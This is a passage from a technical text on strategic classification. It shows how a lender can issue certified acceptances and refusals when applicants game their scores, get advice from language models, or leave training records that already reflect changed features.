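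*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) proposes a model in which people aim for the best response but miss by a random amount. The best cut-off is then less strict than it would be if people responded exactly, and the difference disappears as the error shrinks. Reports also no longer pile up at a single score, so the population changes smoothly as the cut-off moves. This would remove one obstacle to using the equilibrium methods for conformal prediction. But a certifying lender still can't lower its cut-off, because some applicants will hit their target.

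The next table shows what different departures from the best response do to the lender's certificates.

| What some applicants do | Acceptance from 67 | Acceptance above a cut-off of 62 | Refusal up to 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put although climbing would pay | correct | correct | correct |
| Climb but stop short of the cut-off | correct | correct | correct |
| Climb past the cut-off, by no more than 5 points in total | correct | can be false | correct |
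| Climb more than 5 points and stop at the cut-off | can be false | correct | correct |
| Lower their score by mistake | correct | correct | can be false |

The lender can protect refusals from mistaken moves of up to 5 points by certifying them only up to 53, but it has no such remedy for acceptances above 62.

### Advice that lowers the cost of moving

Reach can also grow as people learn. In 2020, Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". They expected their participants to discover easier methods with practice, so they held focus groups to find the most effective tricks and discussed them with every participant at enrolment.

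Language models can now advise anyone on how to raise their score. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) compares this advice with the theoretical best response in five settings, including loans, hiring and law school admissions. In each setting, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised 1,000 simulated applicants, with profiles from real datasets, on how to divide their effort among several features. The models had no access to the decision rule. On average, their advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical response in most settings, and GPT-5's advice raised them more in two. The theoretical response does not always maximize the score, because it weighs a higher score against the effort and uses a linear approximation of the rule.

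The match was looser for individuals. The models spread effort more evenly across features than the theory predicts, and their advice varied more from person to person. The theoretical response could therefore still serve as an approximation when the goal is low average error, but not for a certificate covering scores above 62, which depends on where each applicant stops. Secrecy also looks less useful if a model can give good advice without seeing the rule. All three models are now out of date, and newer ones probably give better advice.

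Xie and colleagues set the cost of changing each feature themselves, so their study can't show whether advice lowers that cost. If it does, the lender's buffer becomes too small, as it was for applicants who could gain 7 points. If the cost per point fell from 0.4 to 0.25, applicants who could gain 5 points before could gain 8. The lender might notice more people showing exactly 67 than before, but it would see the defaults only much later.

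Some features may take almost no effort to change. An applicant who writes a personal statement with a language model can submit nearly any text, so the lender has to consider every statement the applicant might have written unaided. It can certify an acceptance only if all its surviving rules would accept the applicant whatever the statement said.

### Training records that people have already changed

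The certificates require training records that show people's original features. But once a lender has used a rule for a year, its newest records contain the features people reported, which may differ from their original ones.

Retraining on reports as if they were original features can leave large errors in use. Björkegren and colleagues simulated 10,000 people, half of whom found gaming ten times as costly as the other half, and fitted a linear rule to three behaviours. The rule's squared error was 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. After retraining on those responses, the error was 1.9 on the new training data and about 1,500 in use. The next round produced almost the same rule as the first, and the rules kept alternating. After a thousand rounds, the error in use was still above 1,000, although each rule looked accurate in training. A rule fitted to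 account for manipulation had an error of about 7 both in training and in use.

A lender that certifies its acceptances has a different problem if it discards old records, because it then has to keep raising its cut-off. Suppose it accepts scores of 67 and above, and after a year discards its old records. Everyone who got a loan repaid, but the lowest score among them is now 67 instead of 62. The lender can therefore be sure only that the true threshold is at most 67, so it has to raise its cut-off to 72. People with scores from 62 to 66, whom it used to accept, can't reach 72. A year later the cut-off rises to 77, and fewer people are accepted each time, although every certified acceptance is correct.

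The lender can avoid this by keeping its original records. It could also collect new records from people who have no reason to change their features, as the Kenyan researchers did with flat payments, but it would then have to make some loans regardless of score.

If a lender has only reports, it can still issue valid certificates as long as it knows how far people could have moved. It keeps every rule that gives the right label to at least one possible starting point of each recorded person:

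$$V'=\{h\in H : \text{for every record } (z_i,y_i) \text{ some } x\in R^{-1}(z_i) \text{ has } h(x)=y_i\}.$$

Each person's real starting point is among the possible ones, so $V'$ contains the true rule, and the earlier proofs still work with $V'$ in place of the version space. Suppose people may have raised their scores by up to 5 points but never lowered them. A repayer who shows a 62 started at 62 or below, so the true threshold is at most 62, as before. A defaulter who shows a 58 may have started at 53, so the threshold could be as low as 54. The lender can still accept from 67, but it can certify refusals only up to 53.

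A lender that doesn't know how far people can raise their scores could treat altered records as false and use a certificate that tolerates a limited number of them. An altered record counts toward that limit only if the true rule misclassifies it. Repayers who raise their scores are still on the right side of the true threshold, so only defaulters who raise theirs past it count. But there may be many of these defaulters, because everyone who could reach the old cut-off had the same reason to raise their score.

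Suppose the true threshold is 62, ten people start at each score from 40 to 80, and the lender knows all their outcomes. The old cut-off was also 62, so the 50 defaulters who started between 57 and 61 all show a 62. If the lender allows for 50 false records out of 410, every threshold from 57 to 67 remains possible, and it can accept only scores of 72 or higher. If it knows people's reach and uses $V'$ instead, only thresholds from 58 to 62 remain possible, and it can accept scores of 67 or higher.

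A budget that is too small is worse, because it can make certificates false. If the lender allows for only ten false records, the only threshold left is 63. The lender then issues certified refusals to applicants who start at 62, all of whom would repay. The lender can't detect this error from the records, because a threshold of 63 fits them better than the true one.
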